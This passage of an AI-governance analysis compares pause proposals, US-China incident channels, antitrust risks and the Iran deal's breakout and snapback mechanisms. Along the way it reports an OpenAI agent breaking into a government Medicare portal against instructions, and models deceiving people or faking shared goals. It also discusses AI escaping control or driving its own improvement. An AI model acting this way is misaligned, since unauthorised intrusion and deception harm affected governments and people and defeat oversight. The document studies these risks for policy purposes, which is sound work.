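The United States and China have since agreed on a first response that could apply to such a case, at least between themselves. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that both are named after "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matches on both points. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments are separately working on crisis communications between their militaries.

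Notification is a sensible first step because it is much less burdensome than a halt, and the two governments can do it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. It could also prevent a serious mistake. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a Chinese government portal instead of an Australian one, Chinese investigators who traced the intrusion to an American company might reasonably have taken it for espionage. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and an early call from Washington could have prevented this one.

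But Washington would first have had to know about the Medicare breach. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August and told the Australians in September, and the announced terms don't require a company to tell its own government sooner. Even a prompt warning might not be believed. Bessent has also spoken of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and a government that wanted to hide a deliberate attack could blame it on an agent acting against instructions. Intent therefore matters much more for this channel than for the Beijing line. A warning would be far more convincing if it came with the agent's logs, which the company and its government would both be reluctant to hand over.

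Berkowitz noted in September that the announced terms left unclear which incidents would qualify and what notice each side would give. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In if-then terms, the governments have specified the required response (notification) but have defined its trigger only as "serious incidents".

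It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a first exchange took place during trade talks in September, which is presumably why both governments called the November session the "next" one. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The leaders met on 19 November and agreed on human involvement in military decisions, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

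### Triggers that people might have written in 2020

Some advocates of a pause think the world has already passed the point at which an if-then commitment should have applied. They propose retroactive commitments, in which developers do now what they would have had to do if they had made their promises several years ago. They argue that a careful person in 2020 might well have said developers should stop if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals, and that models have since done such things or come very close. Because nobody knows what safeguards would be adequate, they say, companies should pause until safety researchers agree on what is needed and developers have put it in place.

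The Medicare breach fits the argument well. In 2020, an AI agent breaking into a government computer system without being told to would have sounded like an obvious reason to stop and investigate. When it happened, OpenAI responded by sending an email, and Australia responded by closing a website.

The usual reply is that the early triggers were badly chosen. People in 2020 had little idea what advanced AI would look like, and they may have assumed that a system able to deceive its developers would be far more dangerous in other ways than such models turned out to be. Anthropic came to a similar view of a trigger it had actually written down, autonomous replication, when it demoted it to a checkpoint. Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who writes a 2020 trigger today knows which events have occurred and can choose one that fits.

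Advocates of retroactive commitments answer part of this by arguing that it hardly matters whether a model exactly met an old milestone, because the time to pause is when a system looks potentially dangerous, before anyone has proved that it is. This argument addresses borderline cases but not a trigger that has turned out to be a poor sign of danger. The advocates' condition for ending the pause is also very demanding, because safety researchers disagree about a great deal and a few dissenters could prolong it indefinitely.

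Still, the reply that a trigger was badly chosen should not be accepted without conditions, because a developer can say this of any trigger once a model has met it, and by then has a strong interest in saying it. The reply is more persuasive when the developer can point to what it has learned about the danger since the trigger was set, and when it changed the trigger before a model came near it. A treaty could require both, for instance by letting the parties revise a trigger only while no model is near it, or only with the consent of a body that has no stake in the model.

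The argument also bears on which red lines states could accept. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not normally bind a party with respect to events that were over before it came into force. Under a red line based on behaviour, the Medicare breach would therefore not count. One based on ability would cover existing models, because their abilities persist after the treaty takes effect. If a treaty adopted the Beijing wording on cyberattacks and Astra can do what OpenAI's designation implies, the United States would be over the line on the first day. Its negotiators would insist on a higher line, an exemption for existing models, or a rule that counts a model's safeguards as part of the system.

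## Proposals for a collective pause triggered by evaluations

The published red lines don't specify a response, and a company's own policy binds only that company. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023) proposes that when one frontier developer finds a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model, all frontier developers stop related work. A later proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, would give governments a similar duty. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, think it is a mistake to wait for a trigger. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would cap the training of AI models immediately.

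### Who else must stop

Coordinated pausing has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, which here means that it shows such a capability, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
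4. The developer contains the failed model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer, probably with an outside body overseeing the work.
5. Developers resume when their models meet a safety threshold, which might need to be stricter than the one that started the pause.

The halt covers fine-tuning as well as large training runs, and developers must also restrict access to similar models that customers already use. They can't restrict access once a model's weights are public, so Alaga and Schuett ask participants not to release the weights of frontier models. DeepSeek and OpenAI have both since released the weights of strong models.

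The third step distinguishes coordinated pausing from company policies, because it requires developers to pause when a rival's model fails a test. In company policies, a rival's conduct mostly releases a developer from its duties, as in Anthropic's commitments to delay only if competitors are careful or far behind. The reasoning behind the shared pause is that similar models probably have similar capabilities, so a failure in one is evidence about the rest. Pausing together also makes a developer less reluctant to report bad results, since reporting no longer means stopping alone.

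Alaga and Schuett do not define "similar". They suggest that models could be compared by architecture, size, training data or compute, and leave the choice of measure to later research. That choice would affect which companies had to pause and when. Suppose the scheme had been in force on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in Astra. If similarity meant comparable training compute, Anthropic and Google might have had to stop work on their largest models before anyone had tested them for the same ability. If it meant comparable capability, someone would have had to run OpenAI's tests on its competitors' unreleased models, and work on those models would have continued in the meantime.

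It is also unclear whether "cannot rule out" would have counted as a failure. Alaga and Schuett leave the danger threshold open too. They want it very high, because a pause is intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models get through.

A collective pause also gives developers new reasons to manipulate the tests. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and that a lagging company might want one to catch up. The second worry seems more serious to me than it would be under a total halt, because a pause limited to similar models stops the leaders but lets lagging companies continue.

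In an agreement between states, the country that is behind would have reason to want a low danger threshold, and the leader a high one. Alaga and Schuett recommend openness about the tests and protection for whistleblowers. These measures should help against invented test failures, but less against borderline results that a company finds convenient to report.

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought a pause was unlikely to let China catch up meaningfully, because they expected pauses to be short and US export controls to keep advanced chips scarce in China. They also thought Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models because they feared the Communist Party. That last reason now looks weak. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

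Developers whose models did not fail will probably want to end the pause before the one whose model did. If developers keep improving their algorithms during the pause, capabilities could jump when large training runs resume. Banning everything except safety research would not fully prevent this, because some safety techniques also make models more capable. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the compute available for safety work and setting a maximum acceptable gain in capability.

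### From public pressure to law

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who holds the power.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who tells other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides that work may resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, an outside body or both | Whoever publishes the results | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer |
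| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor shared by all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, advised by the auditor |

They accept voluntary pausing only as a stopgap and prefer any of the other versions. A contract would be more binding, but a developer could break it and pay the penalty, since courts in many countries are reluctant to force a company to do what it promised. For the near term they favour the mutual auditor, which would apply the same tests and thresholds to everyone and would have less reason than a developer to overlook a failure. In the long run they want a legal requirement, partly because it is the only version that gives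 a democratically accountable body a say.

Developers would need to trust the shared auditor a great deal. A pause could cost a developer billions of dollars, and Alaga and Schuett doubt that companies would accept one unless the tests were fairly objective and their main competitors had signed up too. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, which later became METR, could do the auditing. METR has since examined Anthropic's research from the inside, but it has no authority to stop anything there, and no other company has agreed to pause based on its findings.

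The Seoul pledge of 2024 resembles the voluntary version without the third step. Each company promised to act on the risks of its own models, but none promised to stop if a competitor's model failed.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of experts in which 93 percent of 51 respondents agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But each respondent could have imagined a different threshold for "sufficiently", so the result is weak evidence that the same people would have agreed to stop work on Astra.

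### Antitrust law and the September 2026 lawsuit

Competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett regard this as one of the main obstacles to their scheme. They suggest that developers could make separate commitments without discussing them, or have an auditor tell the others about a failed test so that competitors don't have to communicate directly.

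Events in September 2026 tested this advice. On 12 September, Amodei published his call for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes four companies that rarely agree endorsing slower development within nine hours. Amodei had written that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption.

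Six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They are seeking triple damages and an injunction.

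*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the responses to it as acceptance. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent.

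If this theory succeeded, separate public commitments would offer little protection, and any promise that depended on competitors' actions would carry some legal risk. The theory may well fail, because US courts generally expect evidence of an agreement beyond similar statements or conduct by competitors, and supporting a slower pace is very different from agreeing to hold back a particular model. The plaintiffs' more useful evidence may be a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirming that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This establishes contact, but the companies could have worked together on safety without agreeing on pace. No court appears to have ruled on the claim by early December.

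If a court did find an agreement, good intentions might not protect the companies. Alaga and Schuett warn that US judges may refuse to weigh the public benefits of an anticompetitive scheme. The Supreme Court took roughly that position in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), when it rejected the argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger the public.

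A formal antitrust exemption looks unlikely. Huamani reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law, and that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers consult regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission. Official guidance could make it safer for companies to share test results, but it would help less with a joint halt. A regulator can explain which conduct it does not intend to challenge, but customers can still sue, as they did in *Buist*. An American waiver also would not remove the legal risk in Europe, where companies have nobody to ask for a waiver, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman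 backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

A law requiring the pause would avoid most of the antitrust problem. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. If a statute ordered all developers to stop when one model failed an evaluation, each would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with its competitors. Antitrust law is therefore a serious objection to a pause by contract, but a much weaker one to a treaty that states carry out through their own legislation.

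### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In 2024, Otto Barten, director of the Dutch nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a treaty in *TIME* under which the parties would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed other proposals and turned the idea into a list of provisions.

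The treaty would begin with a threshold for training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that go into training a model. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and authorities can track the chips that supply the compute. The threshold would only select models for closer examination, since a model could exceed it and still be harmless.

Audits would be compulsory during the development of models above the threshold. AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test the models at intervals the institutes had approved, with access to at least some of the models' inner workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each customer used, and states would track the chip supply through customs data, remote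 monitoring and inspections.

If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that its development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if the United States and China joined. They also reject the exemption in some other proposals that would let an international laboratory train models too risky for anyone else to train.

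Scholefield and colleagues leave the threshold to the institutes. They do not define an unacceptable risk or state what a developer must show before resuming. The proposals they reviewed start regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. It is also unclear who else would have to stop. Barten's earlier version covers potentially unsafe training in general, but the 2025 provision refers only to the model the institutes have judged.

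The role of the institutes also needs more work. In their summary, Scholefield and colleagues give an international network of institutes the authority to pause development, but their detailed provisions make states responsible for enforcing a pause. They also do not explain what happens if the American and Chinese institutes disagree. They note that for security reasons an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results, which is a lot to ask of rivals. When they wrote, China had no official institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

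The burden of proof is also inconsistent. One sentence requires the institutes to "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while the next requires a pause if the institutes determine that it does. Many models are likely to fall between these two standards, in Karnofsky's grey zone.

The choice between the two sentences could change what the treaty does. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If the institutes had to be convinced that a system was safe, they might never approve one above the threshold, and the conditional treaty would in effect ban all such systems.

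### MIRI's cap on training

Scher and colleagues propose a ban openly. Their aim is to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would apply two limits to new training runs:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring.

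Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models. MIRI's upper limit, above which training would be banned, is 10²⁴ FLOP, which is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit.

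To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues considered having the chips destroyed, which would lengthen the "breakout time" a cheating state needed to build a dangerous model. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still use today's AI.

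A compute cap on its own would weaken every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three annually. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about fourfold in fifteen months, enough for a developer to match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the cap. In a little over four years it would fall about 100-fold, so a run at the lower limit could produce what the upper limit allowed at the start. Progress is also uneven. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

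They would therefore also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. They call this "normally a bad idea" but see no way around it. To check compliance, states would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It is still the most intrusive part of the plan, and research ideas are much easier to hide than data centers.

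The coalition could change both limits during the negotiations or after the agreement took effect. A council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want few parties involved in amendments so that the rules can adapt quickly. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal with a fixed timetable, in which all the parties would review the threshold at least once a year in Geneva, and note that some researchers think it should change as often as every couple of months. A small council could probably act faster than a conference of all the parties, but only while the United States and China agreed.

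The ban might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a long record of success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also mention strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The agreement reverses the usual if-then commitment because the halt applies from the start and would end on evidence of safety.

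### Halting on a trigger or halting now

| | Conditional treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the halt | A finding of unacceptable risk | The agreement taking effect |
| Purpose of the compute limit | To select models for audit | To forbid large training runs and monitor medium ones |
| What stops | Development of the model judged too risky | All training above the limit, and some research |
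| What ends the halt | Not specified | Evidence that developers can build superintelligence safely, on conditions still open to debate |

Scher and colleagues object to waiting mainly because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so a trigger may come too late. They add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control who runs it as well as restrict training, and that this control requires more invasive measures. While governments wait, chips continue to spread and states may build secret data centres.

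Events in 2026 support much of this. By the time OpenAI confirmed its suspicions about Astra and METR reported on Anthropic's July models, the developers had already had those models for weeks.

But the same events weaken the case for MIRI's own plan. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could substantially automate AI research, since such a system could find better algorithms and make up for a limit on hardware. METR now thinks that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If so, that point may already have passed, and a cap on training would not stop the systems responsible from running. The agreement would need the controls on running trained models that its designers had hoped to avoid. They warned in 2025 that delay could make the agreement less effective.

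Supporters of a conditional treaty can partly answer the objection about timing. Its audits take place during development, and the institutes could schedule them close together and set a wide safety margin. Governments would also start tracking chips as soon as the treaty took effect, whether or not any model had failed, which addresses much of the worry about hardware. These measures do not help with a sudden advance between audits, or with a dangerous model trained on too little compute for the filter to catch. A compute cap would also miss such a model, which is partly why MIRI would add limits on research.

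The conditional treaty also depends heavily on who decides whether its conditions have been met. A government institute that halts its country's leading company may give a rival state an advantage, and it will know this when it interprets the test results. Scholefield and colleagues would let institutes demand a safety case showing that risks are below a quantified level, as regulators do in other dangerous industries. Since nobody can yet calculate these risks for a frontier model, the institutes would still have a great deal of discretion.

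MIRI's cap needs less judgement at first, because inspectors can count chips and estimate compute without deciding whether a model is dangerous. Later, someone has to make difficult judgements about which research to forbid, when to lower the limits and whether alignment methods are good enough to lift the ban. States that could not agree that a model was dangerous would probably find it just as hard to agree that superintelligence was safe.

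If the parties to a conditional treaty cannot agree that a model is dangerous, though, its developer carries on, whereas MIRI's agreement keeps the ban in place until the parties agree that superintelligence is safe. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether wrongly allowing development would be worse than wrongly banning it.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies a halt, and that governments impose strict rules on other industries for risks hundreds of times less likely. This argument would be strong if governments accepted the 10 percent figure, but the figure comes from expert opinion, which varies widely. In one 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most gave a lower figure. A state that shares the lower estimates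 has much less reason to sign.

Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, but people who accept that estimate can still oppose a long ban. Amodei rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build the technology. He also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On that view, a ban lasting decades would lead to many preventable deaths, and making development safer would be the better policy. MIRI replies that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so extra care by its builders would not be enough.

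Like any if-then commitment, a conditional treaty would be easier for doubters to sign, but those doubters might resist the halt when the institutes reported a dangerous model. Scholefield and colleagues suspect the public and politicians may act only after AI has done concrete harm, so they want compulsory incident reporting to build support. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to adopt their agreement, but hope leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger.

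*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's November principles for legislation, which include a "speed limit" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, as well as evaluators who work inside companies with access like that of employees. A speed limit would be less disruptive than a ban, but regulators would have to measure the pace of research, which METR found difficult even with eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

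*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research and development first and negotiate with China afterwards. The pause would gain time and show China that Washington was serious about a deal, which might resemble MIRI's. If the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. The pause could start without an evaluation, but someone would have to judge China's intentions before ending it. If MIRI's estimate of a six-month lead is still roughly right, the negotiators would have very little time.

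The conditional treaty and the MIRI agreement have similar early steps. Scher and colleagues would introduce the MIRI agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build confidence between states. Scholefield and colleagues would start the conditional treaty with incident reports, security audits and reporting by cloud companies. Governments could take most of these steps before deciding whether a halt should wait for a trigger, and doing so would make either kind of halt easier to verify.

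## The Iran nuclear deal's one-year margin and automatic sanctions

The pause proposals give little detail on how far short of the danger a trigger should lie, or what happens when a powerful state refuses to act on it. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, had detailed provisions for both. Iran accepted limits that kept it about a year from having enough material for a bomb, in return for relief from sanctions. If it broke them, other parties could bring back United Nations sanctions through a procedure that no country could veto. Iran's one-year margin had disappeared long before France, Germany and Britain did this in September 2025, and Russia and China deny that the sanctions are in force.

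### How the limits added up to a year

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share, to under 5 percent for most power reactors and about 90 percent for weapons. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal* puts that amount at 25 kilograms. The before-and-after figures come mostly from the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, published in April 2015.

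| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed | 6,104 installed, 5,060 of them enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment | 20 percent, until 2014 | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Breakout time | 2 to 3 months | At least 12 months | 10 years |

A rough calculation shows how the limits combined. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,800 units, if the discarded material still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Starting with uranium already enriched to 3.67 percent, it takes only about 1,700. Before the deal, Iran had plenty of low-enriched uranium and roughly 10,000 centrifuges running. If each supplied 0.8 units a year, they would have needed about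 two and a half months to produce the 25 kilograms.

The deal let Iran keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas, enough for less than a third of a bomb. Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. In total, this would have taken about 3,900 units of enrichment work, or between eleven and twelve months with 5,060 centrifuges. On the same assumptions, cutting only the centrifuges or only the stock would have given a breakout time of five or six months.

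The cap on enrichment matters because most of the work of reaching weapons grade comes early. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of that work, and enriching it to 60 percent takes about 98 percent.

These limits were set well short of the point of danger, since 301 kilograms of reactor-grade uranium is not a threat. They were also easy to measure, because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could weigh the uranium and count the centrifuges without having to decide whether Iran was dangerous. Of the AI triggers discussed so far, only a limit on computing power might have both advantages, but computing power is a much poorer measure of what a model can do than a uranium stock is of how many bombs could be made from it.

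The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that the one-year breakout estimate assumed Iran would use its declared facilities, although US officials thought it more likely to use secret ones. Partly for this reason, the deal put uranium mills and centrifuge factories under surveillance. The estimate also left out turning the uranium into a weapon, which US intelligence thought would take another year but could proceed in parallel. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* stresses that breakout time measures a country's capability rather than its intent.

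The negotiators also had no way to limit what Iran learned once it stopped complying. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* singles out Iran's experience with 60 percent enrichment and advanced centrifuges. Iran could ship out the uranium and dismantle the machines, but its engineers would keep the knowledge. US officials concluded that even a full return to the limits would no longer restore the one-year margin. An AI treaty would have the same problem, because developers would keep what they learned from building a model even after deleting it.

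### A veto that restores sanctions

Under the usual rules of the UN Security Council, Russia or China could have vetoed any new sanctions on Iran. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), which endorsed the deal, got round this by making the continuation of sanctions relief depend on a vote. The procedure, known as snapback, has five steps:

1. A party complains to a Joint Commission of all the parties, which has 15 days to settle the matter.
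2. If it fails, the complaint can go to foreign ministers for another 15 days, to a three-member advisory board for a non-binding opinion, or to both at once. The commission may then take five more days to consider the board's opinion.
3. If the complainant is still dissatisfied, it may notify the Security Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
4. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would continue the relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
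5. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day, unless it decides otherwise.

Without extensions, the process takes at most 65 days. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution in step four. Russia and China could vote for continued relief but could not use their vetoes to preserve it.

Under the resolution, a party can complain if it believes there has been a serious breach, and neither the inspectors nor the advisory board has to agree. This avoids the deadlock that the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would face if the American and Chinese institutes disagreed about a model. But it also lets a party complain on weak grounds, and the only check within the 30 days is that the complaining party may withdraw its complaint if the parties resolve the issue.

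### No penalty for the American withdrawal

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. The IAEA found Iran exceeding the limits from July 2019. At the Council in 2025, China argued that the American withdrawal had left Iran "with no choice" but to scale back its compliance.

Iran had no equivalent of snapback to use against the United States. It could complain to the Joint Commission, but if it then notified the Security Council, the procedure could only restore sanctions on Iran itself. Its one practical remedy was to stop keeping its own commitments. Iran had reserved that right in the deal, but using it shortened the breakout time the other parties had negotiated to protect.

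The United States argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that it could still trigger snapback after leaving the deal, because the resolution named it as a participant. Most Security Council members rejected the argument, and the sanctions did not return that year.

An AI agreement between the United States and China would need penalties that each side could impose on the other. For example, each could suspend some trade restrictions when it joined, such as American controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths, and restore them if the other broke the agreement. Neither would need a Security Council vote to do so. But a government that regretted the deal could use a minor breach as an excuse to restore its restrictions, so an outside finding of fact would help, even if it were not binding.

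### Snapback in use, August and September 2025

France, Germany and Britain notified the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire (UN Secretary-General, *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)*, 2025). No member proposed the required draft resolution, so South Korea, which took over the Council's presidency in September, submitted one on 8 September (Security Council Report, *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions*, 2025).

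Four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief on 19 September and nine voted against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. Britain said that the Europeans had offered to extend the arrangement if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations, but that Iran had not done so. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

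Russia, China and Iran called the notification "null and void". Russia argued that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and that the Joint Commission had never agreed to start the dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had activated the procedure in January 2020 and that the resolution required only a notification from a party that believed there had been a serious breach. Their reading fits the resolution better, but Russia's objection had some basis because the deal also calls for a complainant to describe its good-faith efforts to use the earlier steps. A treaty could prevent this argument by having a neutral secretariat record when each step begins.

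### What Russia and China could still block

Snapback restored old legal obligations, including an asset freeze and a ban on arms deals, but enforcing them required new decisions. Russia and China have held since October 2025 that the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme ended when the resolution expired that month. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) quotes the Russian delegation repeating this position almost a year later.

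The snapback also revived a sanctions committee, supported by a panel of experts. In March 2026 the United States, then president of the Council, tried to present the committee's regular report. The dispute over the Iran sanctions had also prevented the Council from appointing the year's committee chairs, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). An American objection to Colombia chairing the committee on Haiti contributed to the delay (Security Council Report, *July 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026).

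In June, the Council had to vote on whether to hold a meeting on the subject at all. Eleven members voted in favour and two against, and the meeting went ahead because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes. On 17 September, an American proposal to renew the experts' mandate also got eleven votes, but Russia and China vetoed it. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General had nominated people for the panel a year earlier, but the Council had never approved them. The panel therefore expired without ever having had any members.

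Two weeks later, the United States was seeking a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). The Associated Press had noted after the veto that one possible model was the group of countries that took over monitoring North Korea after Russia ended a similar UN panel in 2024. Such a group can publish evidence of violations but cannot make Russia or China act on it.

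An automatic response in an AI treaty should therefore include its own means of enforcement. If a halt depends on inspectors, the parties need to appoint and fund them in advance, with mandates that continue unless the parties vote to end them.

### Six years from breach to response

Detection worked well at first, with the IAEA verifying Iran's breaches as they occurred. But UN sanctions did not return until more than six years after Iran exceeded the limits in July 2019. In March 2022, a US official put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week, which meant Iran had used up almost all of the one-year margin meant to give other countries time to respond.

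The delay was probably partly because snapback was all-or-nothing. Iran had said it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to abandon its commitments, so a party that used snapback over a few hundred kilograms of uranium risked destroying the deal and losing the remaining inspections. A series of smaller penalties would have been easier to use early.

The sanctions also did nothing to restore the one-year margin. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before the Europeans acted, and attacked again from February 2026. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how the attacks affected Iran's ability to build a weapon. The IAEA estimates that Iran still has 440.9 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to as much as 60 percent, but inspectors have not been able to verify the stockpile since the first attacks. American and Iranian officials say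 that enrichment has not resumed.

### A breakout time for AI

A proposal published in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, would define an AI limit in the same way. Governments would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities, such as improving itself without human help or enabling biological attacks.

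The target is longer than the Iran deal's one year because AI can help build better AI. Half a bomb's worth of uranium does not help anyone enrich the other half, but a model that is most of the way to the danger level can speed up the remaining research. A higher limit would therefore leave disproportionately less time to catch a cheater. Progress is also hard to forecast, so the proposal aims for three years. If that estimate is wrong, the actual margin might still be one year, while a one-year target might leave only four months.

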